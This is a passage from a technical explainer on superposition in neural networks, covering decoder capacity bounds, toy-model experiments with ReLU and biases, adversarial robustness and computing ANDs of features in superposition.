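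$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k},$$

even if each feature's readout weights $v_i$ differ from its direction $w_i$. The table of dot products $v_i \cdot w_j$ has rank at most $m$, and a low-rank table with a diagonal near 1 must have some large entries elsewhere. If $m$ is too small, this is true within every group of about $n/4k$ features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. A counting theorem about graphs then gives at least one readout with $2k$ strong interferers. At least $k$ of these push it in the same direction, and switching on those $k$ together gives an error above $\varepsilon$.

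A ReLU and a bias do not remove this limit for yes-or-no features. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readouts, so if its output is positive exactly when a feature is present, a plain threshold on the weighted sum would work too. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for such thresholds, provided $k$ is below $\sqrt{n}$. The ReLU helps with typical combinations of features. How much it helps depends on which combinations occur and how strong the features are, so there is no single width formula for ReLU decoders.

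Vompa gives a formula for one such case. Fix a set of $k$ active features, draw the directions at random, and ignore noise. All $n$ readouts are then within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

The required width now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. For ten active features out of 10,000, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a 1% failure rate, it is about 1,160 dimensions. The formula is somewhat conservative. At 1,000 dimensions, it gives an upper bound of 7.5% on the failure rate, while the normal approximation gives an estimate of 0.6%.

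*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves a similar result without random directions. Its features are yes-or-no, and each is active independently with probability $p$. The decoder is the usual ReLU readout with the bias

$$b_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|w_i\|^2 - p\sum_{j \neq i} w_i \cdot w_j,$$

which is half the signal plus the average interference, with the sign reversed. If the directions spread evenly over the space and no two overlap much, this decoder reports exactly the right features with high probability for $k$ up to order $m/\log n$. The constants are strict, though. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, even if every overlap were as small as the Welch bound, the theorem would guarantee 99% reliability only up to an average of 3.6 active features.

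The paper also gives an exact test for the worst case. Some choice of biases makes the ReLU decoder correct for every set of up to $k$ yes-or-no features if and only if, for each feature, the $k$ largest positive overlaps plus the absolute values of the $k - 1$ largest negative ones total less than $\|w_i\|^2$. In the random example, a typical feature meets this condition up to $k = 4$ or 5. Another example has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, and each pair overlaps by exactly 1/7 or −1/7. The condition holds for $k = 3$, since 3/7 + 2/7 is below 1, but fails for $k = 4$, since 4/7 + 3/7 = 1. Even so, the paper shows a set of six active features that the decoder recovers correctly with a threshold of 6/7.

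Borobia and colleagues extend the worst-case test to linear probes with any weights and any threshold. For each feature in a given arrangement, they calculate how many features can be active at once with a single probe still reading that feature correctly in every combination. With twice as many random directions as dimensions, the lowest limit for any feature was 3 active features in 50 dimensions and 8 in 400. The limit therefore grew roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, in line with the $k^2$ law.

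### Decoders that search for a sparse explanation

The $k^2$ barrier comes from reading each feature separately. A decoder that estimates all the features together can attribute a raised readout to interference from a feature it has already found. Basis pursuit, the standard method, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the activation vector exactly. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that this method recovers every combination of $k$ active features exactly with a width of order $k \log(n/k)$.

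The guarantee requires the decoder to know the directions and any small group of them to behave almost like perpendicular ones. Random directions satisfy the second condition with high probability when the layer is wide enough, but the pentagon's directions do not. If features 1 and 3 are both active at value 1, basis pursuit returns only feature 2, at 0.618, because this produces the same activations with a smaller sum of feature values.

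| Decoder | Combinations covered | Width, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, to within a tolerance | Every set of $k$ | About $k^2 \log n$ |
| Linear readout with a bias and ReLU, yes-or-no features | Every set of $k$ | About $k^2 \log n$ |
| Linear readout with a threshold, random directions | A fixed set, with high probability | $k \log n$ |
| Basis pursuit | Every set of $k$ | $k \log(n/k)$ |

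Sparse autoencoders usually apply one weighted sum and one nonlinearity, so they belong with the thresholded readouts. These widths apply to reading values that a layer already stores, and computing new features from those values requires more width.

If two different combinations of $k$ features collide, meaning they give the same activation vector, no decoder can tell them apart. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ feature directions that sums to zero. If the directions are random, such a combination almost never exists when $2k \leq m$, so with perfect precision the example layer could hold any 500 of its features without a collision.

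Limited precision matters little when few features are active. Identifying which ten of 10,000 features are active takes about 111 bits, and 1,000 coordinates could hold that many even if each took only two values. The vector can hold enough information, so the limits on linear and ReLU decoders come mostly from how they read it.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues use this dependence on the decoder to define two kinds of superposition. A feature in superposition is in linear superposition if some linear decoder reaches the required $R^2$ for it, and in non-linear superposition otherwise. The two sparse features on a line are in non-linear superposition.

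Linear readouts can accurately recover only slightly more uncorrelated features than a layer has dimensions. The rank argument behind the error of 9 above also shows that the best linear $R^2$ scores of uncorrelated features add up to at most $m$, the number of dimensions. In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,111 such features can score 0.9 or more, however many the layer stores. With 10,000 features, the average score is at most 0.1.

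Correlations can remove this limit. As an extreme case, suppose two features always have the same value $f$, and a one-dimensional layer stores both with the direction $1/\sqrt{2}$. Then $h = \sqrt{2}f$, and each readout is $h/\sqrt{2} = f$. Half of this correct value comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature's interference. Prieto and colleagues show more generally that if the feature values vary in only $m$ independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them exactly, and the interference on each feature is proportional to that feature's value.

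Real text falls between these extremes, so the calculations for random directions apply only partly. They assume that the directions of features are unrelated to which features are active together. If features that occur together also have similar directions, interference between active features helps, but an absent feature in the same cluster will receive much more interference than $\sqrt{k/m}$ predicts.

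"Linearly readable" also means different things in different papers. For a million independent features, ten of them active at a time, the argument of Garg and colleagues requires 22,100 dimensions. Each feature's linear readout is then always within 0.5 of the true value, so they would call the features linearly accessible. But the best linear $R^2$ averages about 0.02, so almost all of the features are in non-linear superposition by Prieto and colleagues' definition. Both descriptions are correct because a feature that is active on one input in 100,000 has so little variance that even slight interference swamps it on average, although a cutoff at 0.5 would identify it every time.

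### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe is a linear readout fitted to activations to predict a chosen property. It can fail on a feature that the layer stores well, and one possible reason is the scoring rule. In the example with 10,000 features, the best linear probe has an average $R^2$ of at most 0.1, while the same weighted sum with a cutoff at 0.5 gets at least one feature wrong on about one input in 350.

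A linear probe with a cutoff can also fail. Suppose the pentagon stores yes-or-no features, with at most two active at once. A lookup table could then always tell whether feature 1 is active, but no linear probe can, whatever its weights and cutoff. The vectors for the pairs (1, 3) and (1, 4) have their midpoint at $0.191\,w_1$. This point also lies on the segment between the origin, where no feature is active, and $0.618\,w_1$, where features 2 and 5 are active. If a straight boundary separated the two vectors that include feature 1 from the two that don't, this point would have to be on both sides of it, which is impossible.

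If a linear probe cannot read a feature from a layer's activations, no single unit in the next layer can pick it out either, because each unit also starts with a weighted sum. Several layers together might be able to. To show that the feature is missing, a researcher would need inputs that differ in the feature but produce the same activation vector.

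## What small trained networks learn to do with ReLU and bias

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know every feature and can switch each one on or off, so they can check directly whether a network stores it. They can also train small networks on this data to see which directions and biases training finds, which the capacity results don't establish.

### The 2022 toy model

Most of these experiments follow a design by Elhage and colleagues. The network compresses $n$ feature values into $m$ activations, then computes the estimates $\hat f_i$ with the ReLU decoder from the pentagon example, now with a separate bias $b_i$ for each feature.

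Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise

$$L = \text{average of } \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs.

In the main comparison, 20 features share 5 dimensions, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before it. Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network stored more than five, at first by placing less important features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At the highest sparsity, all the features overlapped, some of the overlaps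 were positive, and the network learned negative biases. A larger version with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave similar results.

Dropped features have positive biases. A dropped feature has a direction of length zero, so its output is the constant $\text{ReLU}(b_i)$, and the constant with the smallest squared error is the feature's average value. For $p = 0.05$, this average is 0.025. Counting every nonzero output as a detected feature would therefore mark the dropped features as "on" for every input.

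### Why the ReLU changes the best solution

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss in two. For the network without a ReLU it is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2.$$

The first sum measures the loss from not storing features at full length, and the paper calls the corresponding gain "feature benefit". The second sum measures interference. If two equally important features lie on a line, dropping one gives a total loss of 1. Storing them at +1 and −1 reduces the first sum to 0 but raises the second to 2, because each feature interferes with the other. Shortening both directions to 0.71 lowers the total to 1, which is no better than dropping one.

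For the ReLU network, the paper sorts inputs by how many features are active. The empty input contributes $\sum_i \text{ReLU}(b_i)^2$ (with equal importances), a penalty on positive biases only. Inputs with one active feature of value 1 contribute

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2.$$

On the line, with no bias, each interference term is now $\text{ReLU}(-1)^2 = 0$. Negative interference adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active, so the network can store the second feature as well.

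A negative bias also lets ReLU remove interference from small positive overlaps. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of several others, and all have length 1. Without a bias, switching the feature on adds a squared error of 0.04 to the estimate of each of the others. A bias of −0.2 removes these errors but lowers the feature's own estimate from 1 to 0.8, which adds a single squared error of 0.04. The bias therefore reduces the total error if the feature overlaps with at least two others in this way, and longer directions can recover some of the lost signal.

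All this depends on features rarely being active together, because a ReLU can't correct negative interference that lowers the value of an active feature. With 20 features and $p = 0.01$, about 91% of nonempty inputs have exactly one active feature, compared with only 31% at $p = 0.1$.

If the directions all have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimising the interference term resembles the Thomson problem of spreading mutually repelling charges over a sphere. This helps to explain why the trained networks contain regular shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the features formed small groups, with each group perpendicular to the rest. Their measure of how much of a dimension feature $i$ has to itself can be written as

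$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself, so a feature that overlaps with no other has a share of 1. The measured shares clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions). Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra have only negative overlaps, while pentagons and square antiprisms also have positive ones and so benefit from a negative bias.

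### Sudden changes between dropping and sharing

Elhage and colleagues isolated the choice between these outcomes by training networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first and varied $p$ from 1 to 0.01, training ten networks for each setting. Each network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

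A short calculation shows where the sharpness comes from. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second have importance $I$, no larger than 1. Dropping the second feature costs its variance times its importance, $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Storing the two at +1 and −1 with no bias causes errors only when both are active. Each estimate is then too low by the smaller of the two values, which costs $p^2(1+I)/6$ on average. The two costs are equal at

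$$p = \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}.$$

For equally important features this is 0.57, and for $I = 0.1$ it is 0.16. Just below the crossing, sharing is better, and just above it, dropping is better. The length of the best second direction therefore jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through the values in between. (Freely trained lengths and biases could move the crossing somewhat.)

Larger arrangements also change abruptly. With five features in a plane and $p = 0.05$, making one feature rarer gradually distorted the pentagon. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

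Training by gradient descent doesn't reliably find these best solutions. It often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues trained each two-dimensional network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. A single run may well end up with a different arrangement from the one in their diagrams.

### Thousands of identical features

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found that a narrow network treats features differently even when all are equally frequent and equally important. The experiments used 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average, with values between 0 and 2. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length, and the biases split in the same way. The group with almost zero length shrank as the layer became wider and vanished at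 a critical width.

The explanation is a comparison of two costs. A dropped feature costs its variance, whatever the width. A stored feature costs whatever error the interference causes, and this grows with the number of active features $k$ and falls with the width. In a narrow layer, storing everything would add more interference than it saves, so some features have to go. The costs become comparable at a width of order

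$$k \log\frac{n}{k},$$

which for these numbers is 265, up to a constant factor. Basis pursuit needs a width of the same order to recover every combination of $k$ features, but the toy network has a much easier task. It applies a single ReLU and only has to keep the average error low.

Even below the critical width, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Guo and colleagues show that perpendicular storage is never the best option for sparse, independent features, because adding one more feature opposite an existing one removes an error of order $p$ and adds an error of order $p^2$. Above the critical width, doubling the width roughly halved the loss. When some features were more frequent than others, the networks stored the frequent ones first, gave them more room, and used less negative biases for them.

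The number of features a layer stores also depends on the training method, not just on the data and the layer's width. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. Their networks had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. With strong weight decay, the networks left most features unstored. With weak weight decay, or a reversed version that pushed the directions towards length 1, they stored nearly all of them.

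### Correlated features

The features so far occur independently, unlike the words in a text. Elhage and colleagues ran small tests with pairs of features that always appear together. With two pairs in a plane, the members of each pair took perpendicular directions. With three pairs there was no room for this, and the members lay side by side. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions, where their interference caused no error. As the three pairs became less sparse, the two features in each pair began to merge, and from about $p = 0.25$ they shared a single direction that stored their sum and lost their difference.

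Prieto and colleagues studied richer patterns of correlation, first training networks on 12 features arranged in a cycle, like the months, so that neighbours tended to be active together. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU network did nearly the same as a linear one, placing the features in a circle so that active neighbours helped to reconstruct each other. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the negative interference. With 12, there was room for every feature to have a perpendicular direction, so neither method was necessary.

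The next experiment used real text. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions, and each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. The network trained on about 1.6 million passages. The reconstruction $R^2$ for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames was close to zero when the words were presented alone, but above 0.5 in real passages. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction.

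In this network, the bias helps remove interference from related words rather than random noise. Related words raise the readout for "Beatles" whether or not the word itself is present. The negative bias and the ReLU remove most of this false signal when "Beatles" is absent, but when it is present, its own contribution lifts the total above the threshold. The decoding region for "Beatles" therefore covers the word when it appears with related words but mostly misses it when it appears alone. A researcher who tested this network one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that it had hardly stored the word.

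Both mechanisms can operate in one network. Prieto and colleagues tested an 800-dimensional layer, requiring an $R^2$ of 0.5 for a word to count as recovered. They found that the 522 most frequent words were readable without a ReLU and that another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. More than half of the vocabulary falls into neither group, presumably because the network recovered those words too poorly to meet the threshold.

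Weight decay has a different effect here than in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for each of the $n$ stored features, so the squared lengths add up to about $n$. If the data vary in only $m$ main ways, a network can use the correlations instead, with squared lengths that add up to only $m$. Weight decay therefore favours the arrangement in which the directions of related words reinforce one another. Independent features allow no such arrangement, so the network drops some of them. In the text experiment, clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions, faded at 800, and returned at 800 with weight decay.

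### Training against attacks

A threshold that works for ordinary inputs can fail on inputs designed to exceed it. If an attacker slightly changes many features whose directions overlap with a target feature's, their small contributions add up in the target's readout. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10% of the average input length and found that, as superposition formed, networks became more than three times as vulnerable. Training networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks of 80% of the input length.

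Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, followed this up by training networks on 100 features in 20 dimensions at 30 levels of sparsity. Training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference on average as the robust one. But the amount of superposition did not alone determine how vulnerable a network was. Vulnerability dipped at the sparsity levels where features formed opposite pairs, perhaps because only one other feature can then interfere with each feature.

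*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues that robust training reduces superposition because the network drops the features that are easiest to attack. In the main test, 30 strong features had values up to 6 and 70 weak ones up to 0.2. At all four sparsity levels, the robust network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels.

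The design makes this result hard to avoid. At the sparsest level, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 5.7, so a typical input has a length of 9 or 10. An attack a tenth of that length can change a feature by about 0.9, more than four times a weak feature's maximum value, so no network could protect a weak feature. In a more informative preliminary experiment with 100 equally strong features, robust training also led the networks to drop more of them.

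In image classifiers, the effect of robust training on superposition varies with the task and the size of the network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity was spread over its units. Robust training raised this estimate by up to a factor of two on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. It also lowered the estimate in networks with 8 hidden units and raised it in networks with 512. The true features of these classifiers are unknown, but the same estimate had tracked superposition closely in 100 toy networks (a correlation of 0.94). Robustness therefore does not seem to always require less superposition outside the toy model.

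### Other output functions

If the point of the ReLU is to make small and negative readouts harmless, other functions with that property should work as well. A student project, *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, compares six of them, mainly with 10 features in 5 dimensions:

| Output function | What the networks did as features became sparser |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Stored extra features in opposite pairs, then overlapped all of them |
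| GELU and SiLU (smooth versions of ReLU) | Also formed opposite pairs, but usually put at most two features on one dimension |
| Sigmoid (outputs between 0 and 1) | Overlapped features at every sparsity level above zero |
| SoLU (each readout times its share in a softmax) | Overlapped all features at every level |
| Tanh (outputs between −1 and 1) | Kept almost entirely to the most important features, like a linear network |

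Tanh shows that a function must remove interference, not just be nonlinear. It is as curved as the sigmoid, but it turns a negative readout into a negative output, which is an error when the correct value is zero.

The project's count of features per dimension can be too high. In a run with 200 features and 20 dimensions, it gives almost 20 features per dimension for the sigmoid and SoLU, although there were only 10 per dimension to store. The measure adds up squared lengths, so long directions inflate it, and a sigmoid needs large readouts to output anything close to 1. The result that only ReLU networks stay at exactly two features per dimension over a range of sparsity levels looks more solid.

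*Controlling Superposition* varies the slope of a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant, the slope, instead of setting them to zero. A slope of 0 gives the ordinary ReLU, and a slope of 1 gives no nonlinearity. In a toy model with two dimensions, raising the slope gradually reduced the overlap between stored features. The boundaries between the linear regions of the plane were concentrated around the feature directions while the features were in superposition, and disappeared when superposition did.

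A nonlinearity can suppress interference without a threshold. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analysed networks that have no biases and raise each readout to an odd power, such as its cube. Cubing leaves 1 unchanged but turns an interference of 0.1 into 0.001. They measured how far a network can reduce the loss below that of always outputting zero. Without superposition, or without the nonlinearity, the reduction is at most of order $pm$. With both cubing and superposition, it can reach order $pm^3$, provided there are more than $m^3$ features and $p$ is below about $1/m^3$. In ten dimensions ($m = 10$), that is the difference between roughly ten features and roughly a thousand, ignoring constants. Cubing also distorts graded values (0.5 becomes 0.125). It shrinks interference but never makes it exactly zero,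 so it doesn't divide the space into regions with definite edges.

### Is a nonlinearity needed at all?

Roe and Goldstein challenged the assumption that superposition needs a nonlinear function in the network. They trained a network with 100 features, two dimensions and no ReLU. Every training input had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Each of the other 99 was present with a probability of 95%, at a value of at most 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target alone:

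$$\ell = (\hat f_t - f_t)^2.$$

The network was tested by switching on one feature at a time and checking whether that feature's output was the largest, which it was for 31 of the 100 features. The failures occurred where a neighbouring direction was slightly longer. A network trained on inputs with only one active feature could easily get more than 50 right.

In reply, a researcher who had tried almost the same loss at Apollo Research argued that ignoring the inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy. A network has to both store features and read them back, and the difficult part is reading them back without also outputting features that are absent.

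An extreme case supports the objection. If only the target is ever active, and all 100 features share the direction +1 in a single dimension, every output equals the target's value. The loss is then zero, even though it is impossible to tell from the activation which feature was on. Under the ordinary loss, with 100 directions of length 1 spread evenly around a circle, a single active feature of value 1 would produce a total squared error of 49, while always outputting zero would produce an error of only 1.

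Roe and Goldstein largely accepted the point about the loss. They said that choosing the target amounts to a selection step at the end of the network, which filters out the interference and so acts as a hidden nonlinearity. They defended the experiment by arguing that real networks may well have effective ways of handling a lot of interference, and noted that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also scores the probability of the correct class. But that probability falls when the scores of the wrong classes rise, so cross-entropy, unlike their loss, still penalises false signals.

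The objection refutes any claim that a linear network can read back many independent features, but the experiment does show how strongly the results depend on the scoring rule.

Less drastic changes to the loss also affect what networks learn. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network that computes new outputs from 100 features. Raising errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them led the network to handle all 100 about equally well, because a few large errors then add far more to the loss than many small ones. Superposition without any nonlinearity is still clearest when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues used a purely linear decoder to recover the twelve months from their text network with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although none of the month directions were perpendicular.

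### From toy models to large networks

The toy experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that a ReLU with suitable biases can make it worthwhile. They can't show how common superposition is in large networks, because the researchers chose how sparse and important the features were, and usually made them independent. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over, and suspect that the neat geometric shapes are at least partly specific to their setup.

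Sparsity is the assumption that matters most. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences into progressively fewer dimensions. Their estimate of the number of features never rose above the number of dimensions, and performance collapsed when the layer became too narrow. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so a threshold has little to filter out.

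The position of the ReLU also matters. In the standard toy model, the hidden layer is linear and the ReLU acts on the output, after the readout. Elhage and colleagues also tried a ReLU in the hidden layer. When that layer had biases, training made them all positive, which kept the units in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged. A network doesn't need a hidden nonlinearity to rebuild its input, whereas the hidden units of a language model have to compute something.

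Direct tests on larger networks are harder to interpret. In *Controlling Superposition*, replacing the ReLUs in one block of the image classifier InceptionV1 with leaky ones concentrated its predictions on a few classes. In one case it labelled 1,093 of 4,096 images "buckle". Interference could cause this, but so could the loss of any other computation that relied on those ReLUs. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust image classifiers better than those of ordinary ones. They take this as a sign of less superposition, although they could not directly measure or change superposition in those networks.

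Liu and colleagues found the best quantitative match between toy networks and language models. When their toy networks stored nearly all features, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the width $m$, because the squared overlap between crowded directions is about $1/m$. Four families of open language models followed approximately the same rule, which is notable because the toy model has no transformer layers and rebuilds its input instead of predicting the next word. However, this agreement is evidence about overlap, not thresholds. Liu and colleagues found that the ReLU and biases made no difference to the scaling, and a language model's final layer turns its readouts into word probabilities with a softmax, which doesn't set any of them to zero.

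## Computing new features while clearing away interference

The networks in most of these experiments only reconstruct their input. A language model also has to compute new features from stored ones, such as "French question" from "French" and "question". Reading a stored feature requires one weighted sum to fall on the correct side of a threshold. A new feature depends on several stored features, so the interference in their readouts adds up, and the result must contain little enough interference for the next layer to use it.

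### Why an AND is harder than a readout

For yes-or-no features, a single ReLU computes the AND of two values:

$$\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1),$$

which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. In superposition, the unit receives readouts instead of the true values. Suppose only "French" is active, and interference makes the readouts 1.3 for "French" and 0.3 for "question". A cutoff at 0.5 would classify each of them correctly. Their sum is 1.6, however, so the AND unit outputs 0.6 when it should output zero.

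Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out what this costs when the directions are random. They asked how many dimensions the stored vector needs for a layer of threshold units to get every output right with high probability. Let $a = \sqrt{2 \ln k}$ and $b = \sqrt{2 \ln (n-k)}$, which are roughly the largest interference, in standard deviations, among the active and the inactive features. To leading order, the required number of dimensions is

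$$k(a+b)^2 \text{ to read every feature}, \qquad k(3a+b)^2 \text{ to compute the AND of every pair}.$$

A cutoff for reading features must lie between the lowest active readout and the highest inactive one. A cutoff for ANDs must lie between the sum of the two lowest active readouts and the sum of the highest active and highest inactive readouts, so it depends on three extreme active readouts instead of one. With $n = k^4$, computing ANDs takes 50/18 (about 2.8) times as many dimensions as reading features does. This ratio falls towards 1 as the number of inactive features grows, because their extremes then dominate both cases.

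The bias sets the cutoff for an AND, and its value strongly affects accuracy. A cutoff above 1.5, the midpoint between one active feature and two, works better because the many inactive features produce larger extremes. Li and colleagues simulated 1,024 active features with $n = k^4$ and 35% more dimensions than the formula requires. Their higher cutoff got every AND right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, compared with 2 trials for a cutoff of 1.5.

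A network could instead threshold each feature first and then combine the cleaned values, which needs only the smaller number of dimensions. But that takes one unit per feature, and a layer in superposition has fewer units than features.

### Sharing units between ANDs

A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair with a separate unit would take 499,500 units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that far fewer units are enough if few features are active at once. Each unit adds up a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the units whose subsets include both features of a pair gives the AND of that pair.

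A small case with hand-picked subsets shows how this works. Take eight features, A to H, and fourteen units with these subsets:

ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG, BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH, EFGH.

Every pair of features appears in exactly three units, and every trio in exactly one. The fourteen units have to supply 28 ANDs.

Suppose A and B are active. The units ABCD, ABEF and ABGH each output 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the others output zero. The reading for "A and B" is the average of those three units, which is 1. The reading for "A and C" averages ABCD, ACEG and ACFH. ABCD fires because of B, which is a false positive for "A and C". The other two units are off, so the reading is only 1/3.

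| Active features | Reading if both members of the pair are active | If one is | If neither is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1/3 | 0 or 1/3 |
| A, B, C | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 or 1/3 |
| A, B, C, D | 5/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

A cutoff of 0.8 classifies all 28 ANDs correctly when at most three features are active. With four active, the false AND "A and E" has a value of 1, the same as a true AND when only two features are active, so no fixed cutoff works for both cases.

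Suppose each unit's random subset includes each feature with probability $p$, and $k$ features are active. If only one member of a pair is active, the pair's AND should be 0 but averages $(k-1)p$, because each shared unit outputs the number of other active features in its subset. For example, if 20,000 units each include 5% of 10,000 features, each pair shares about 50 units. With three features active, the AND averages about 0.1 when one member of the pair is active and about 1.05 when both are. The layer provides about 50 million ANDs, or 2,500 per unit.

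Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed $k$, a width of order $(\log n)^8/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to read every AND to within $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input. This result describes how the width grows with $n$ rather than practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that $(\log_2 n)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million features. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula, taken literally, gives more units than there are pairs of features.

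Storing the inputs in superposition makes the task harder because each unit also sums the interference in its subset's readouts. In the example with 10,000 features, a subset has about 500 members. If the features have random directions in 20,000 dimensions, the interference in a unit's sum has a standard deviation of 0.27. In 1,000 dimensions it would be 1.2, above the threshold. With $p$ of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, keeping the interference below the threshold requires a width of order $(nk)^{2/3}$. The paper's abstract also gives $n^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, but its theorem for this case gives the smaller $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$. A smaller width is plausible because averaging over many units cancels some of the interference that exceeds the threshold.

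A probe can find the AND of two features even in an untrained layer. Hänni and colleagues take a layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases. For each pair of features, they add the outputs of the units where the two features have weights of the same sign and subtract the outputs of the units where the signs differ. If the weights have variance 1 and only these two features are active, the first group's average output is 0.80 and the second's is 0.33. If only one of the features is active, both groups average 0.40 and the difference is zero on average.

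### How errors grow from layer to layer

Suppose every true feature reads 0.95 instead of 1, and each layer computes the AND of two features from the layer before. The first AND gives 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. The error doubles at each layer, so the next three layers give 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20, and the fifth gives zero, which means false even though all the original features were true.

Hänni and colleagues therefore require each readout to be within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1, not just on the right side of a cutoff. They argue that with only a cutoff, there may be no single layer that makes the AND of two readable features readable. Their example is a point $(x, y)$ with both coordinates between −1 and 1, where one feature is present when $x > 0$ and the other when $y > 0$.

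The example doesn't prove this, because $x - \text{ReLU}(x - y)$ equals the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both are. A unit with a bias of 1 can supply $x$, since $x + 1$ is never negative on the square. The concern still holds in practice, because the output at (0.01, 0.01) is only 0.01, so slight noise can reverse the answer.

Two ReLUs with different biases can stop the errors from growing:

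$$\text{round}(x) = 3\,\big[\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)\big].$$

This function maps everything below 1/3 to 0 and everything above 2/3 to 1. Applying it after each AND restores 0.90 to exactly 1, so the chain can continue indefinitely. A single ReLU with a negative bias removes small false signals but also weakens true ones. Rounding corrects both errors, but only for features that are either present or absent. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it only moves a reading closer to 0 or 1, turning 0.4 into 0.2 and 0.6 into 0.8, so a reading on the wrong side of 1/2 moves further from its correct value.

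### Correcting more features than there are units

The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues rounds the layer's coordinates, because rounding every feature separately would again take at least one unit per feature. It reads all the features with a linear readout and writes each one to a small random set of coordinates, with a random sign for each. It then rounds each coordinate to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using eight ReLUs. Few features are active, so a coordinate usually receives a signal from at most one of them, and its correct value is then −1, 0 or 1. Anything else it receives is error, which rounding removes if it is below 1/3.

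The number of features is limited because each coordinate also collects readout errors from the inactive features that write to it. A feature writes to each coordinate with probability $1/\sqrt{mk}$, where $m$ is the number of coordinates and $k$ is the number of active features. With a million coordinates, two million features and four active, each coordinate collects errors from about 1,000 features. If random directions store the features, each readout error is about 0.002. The errors have random signs, so they partly cancel and add up to about 0.06, safely below 1/3.

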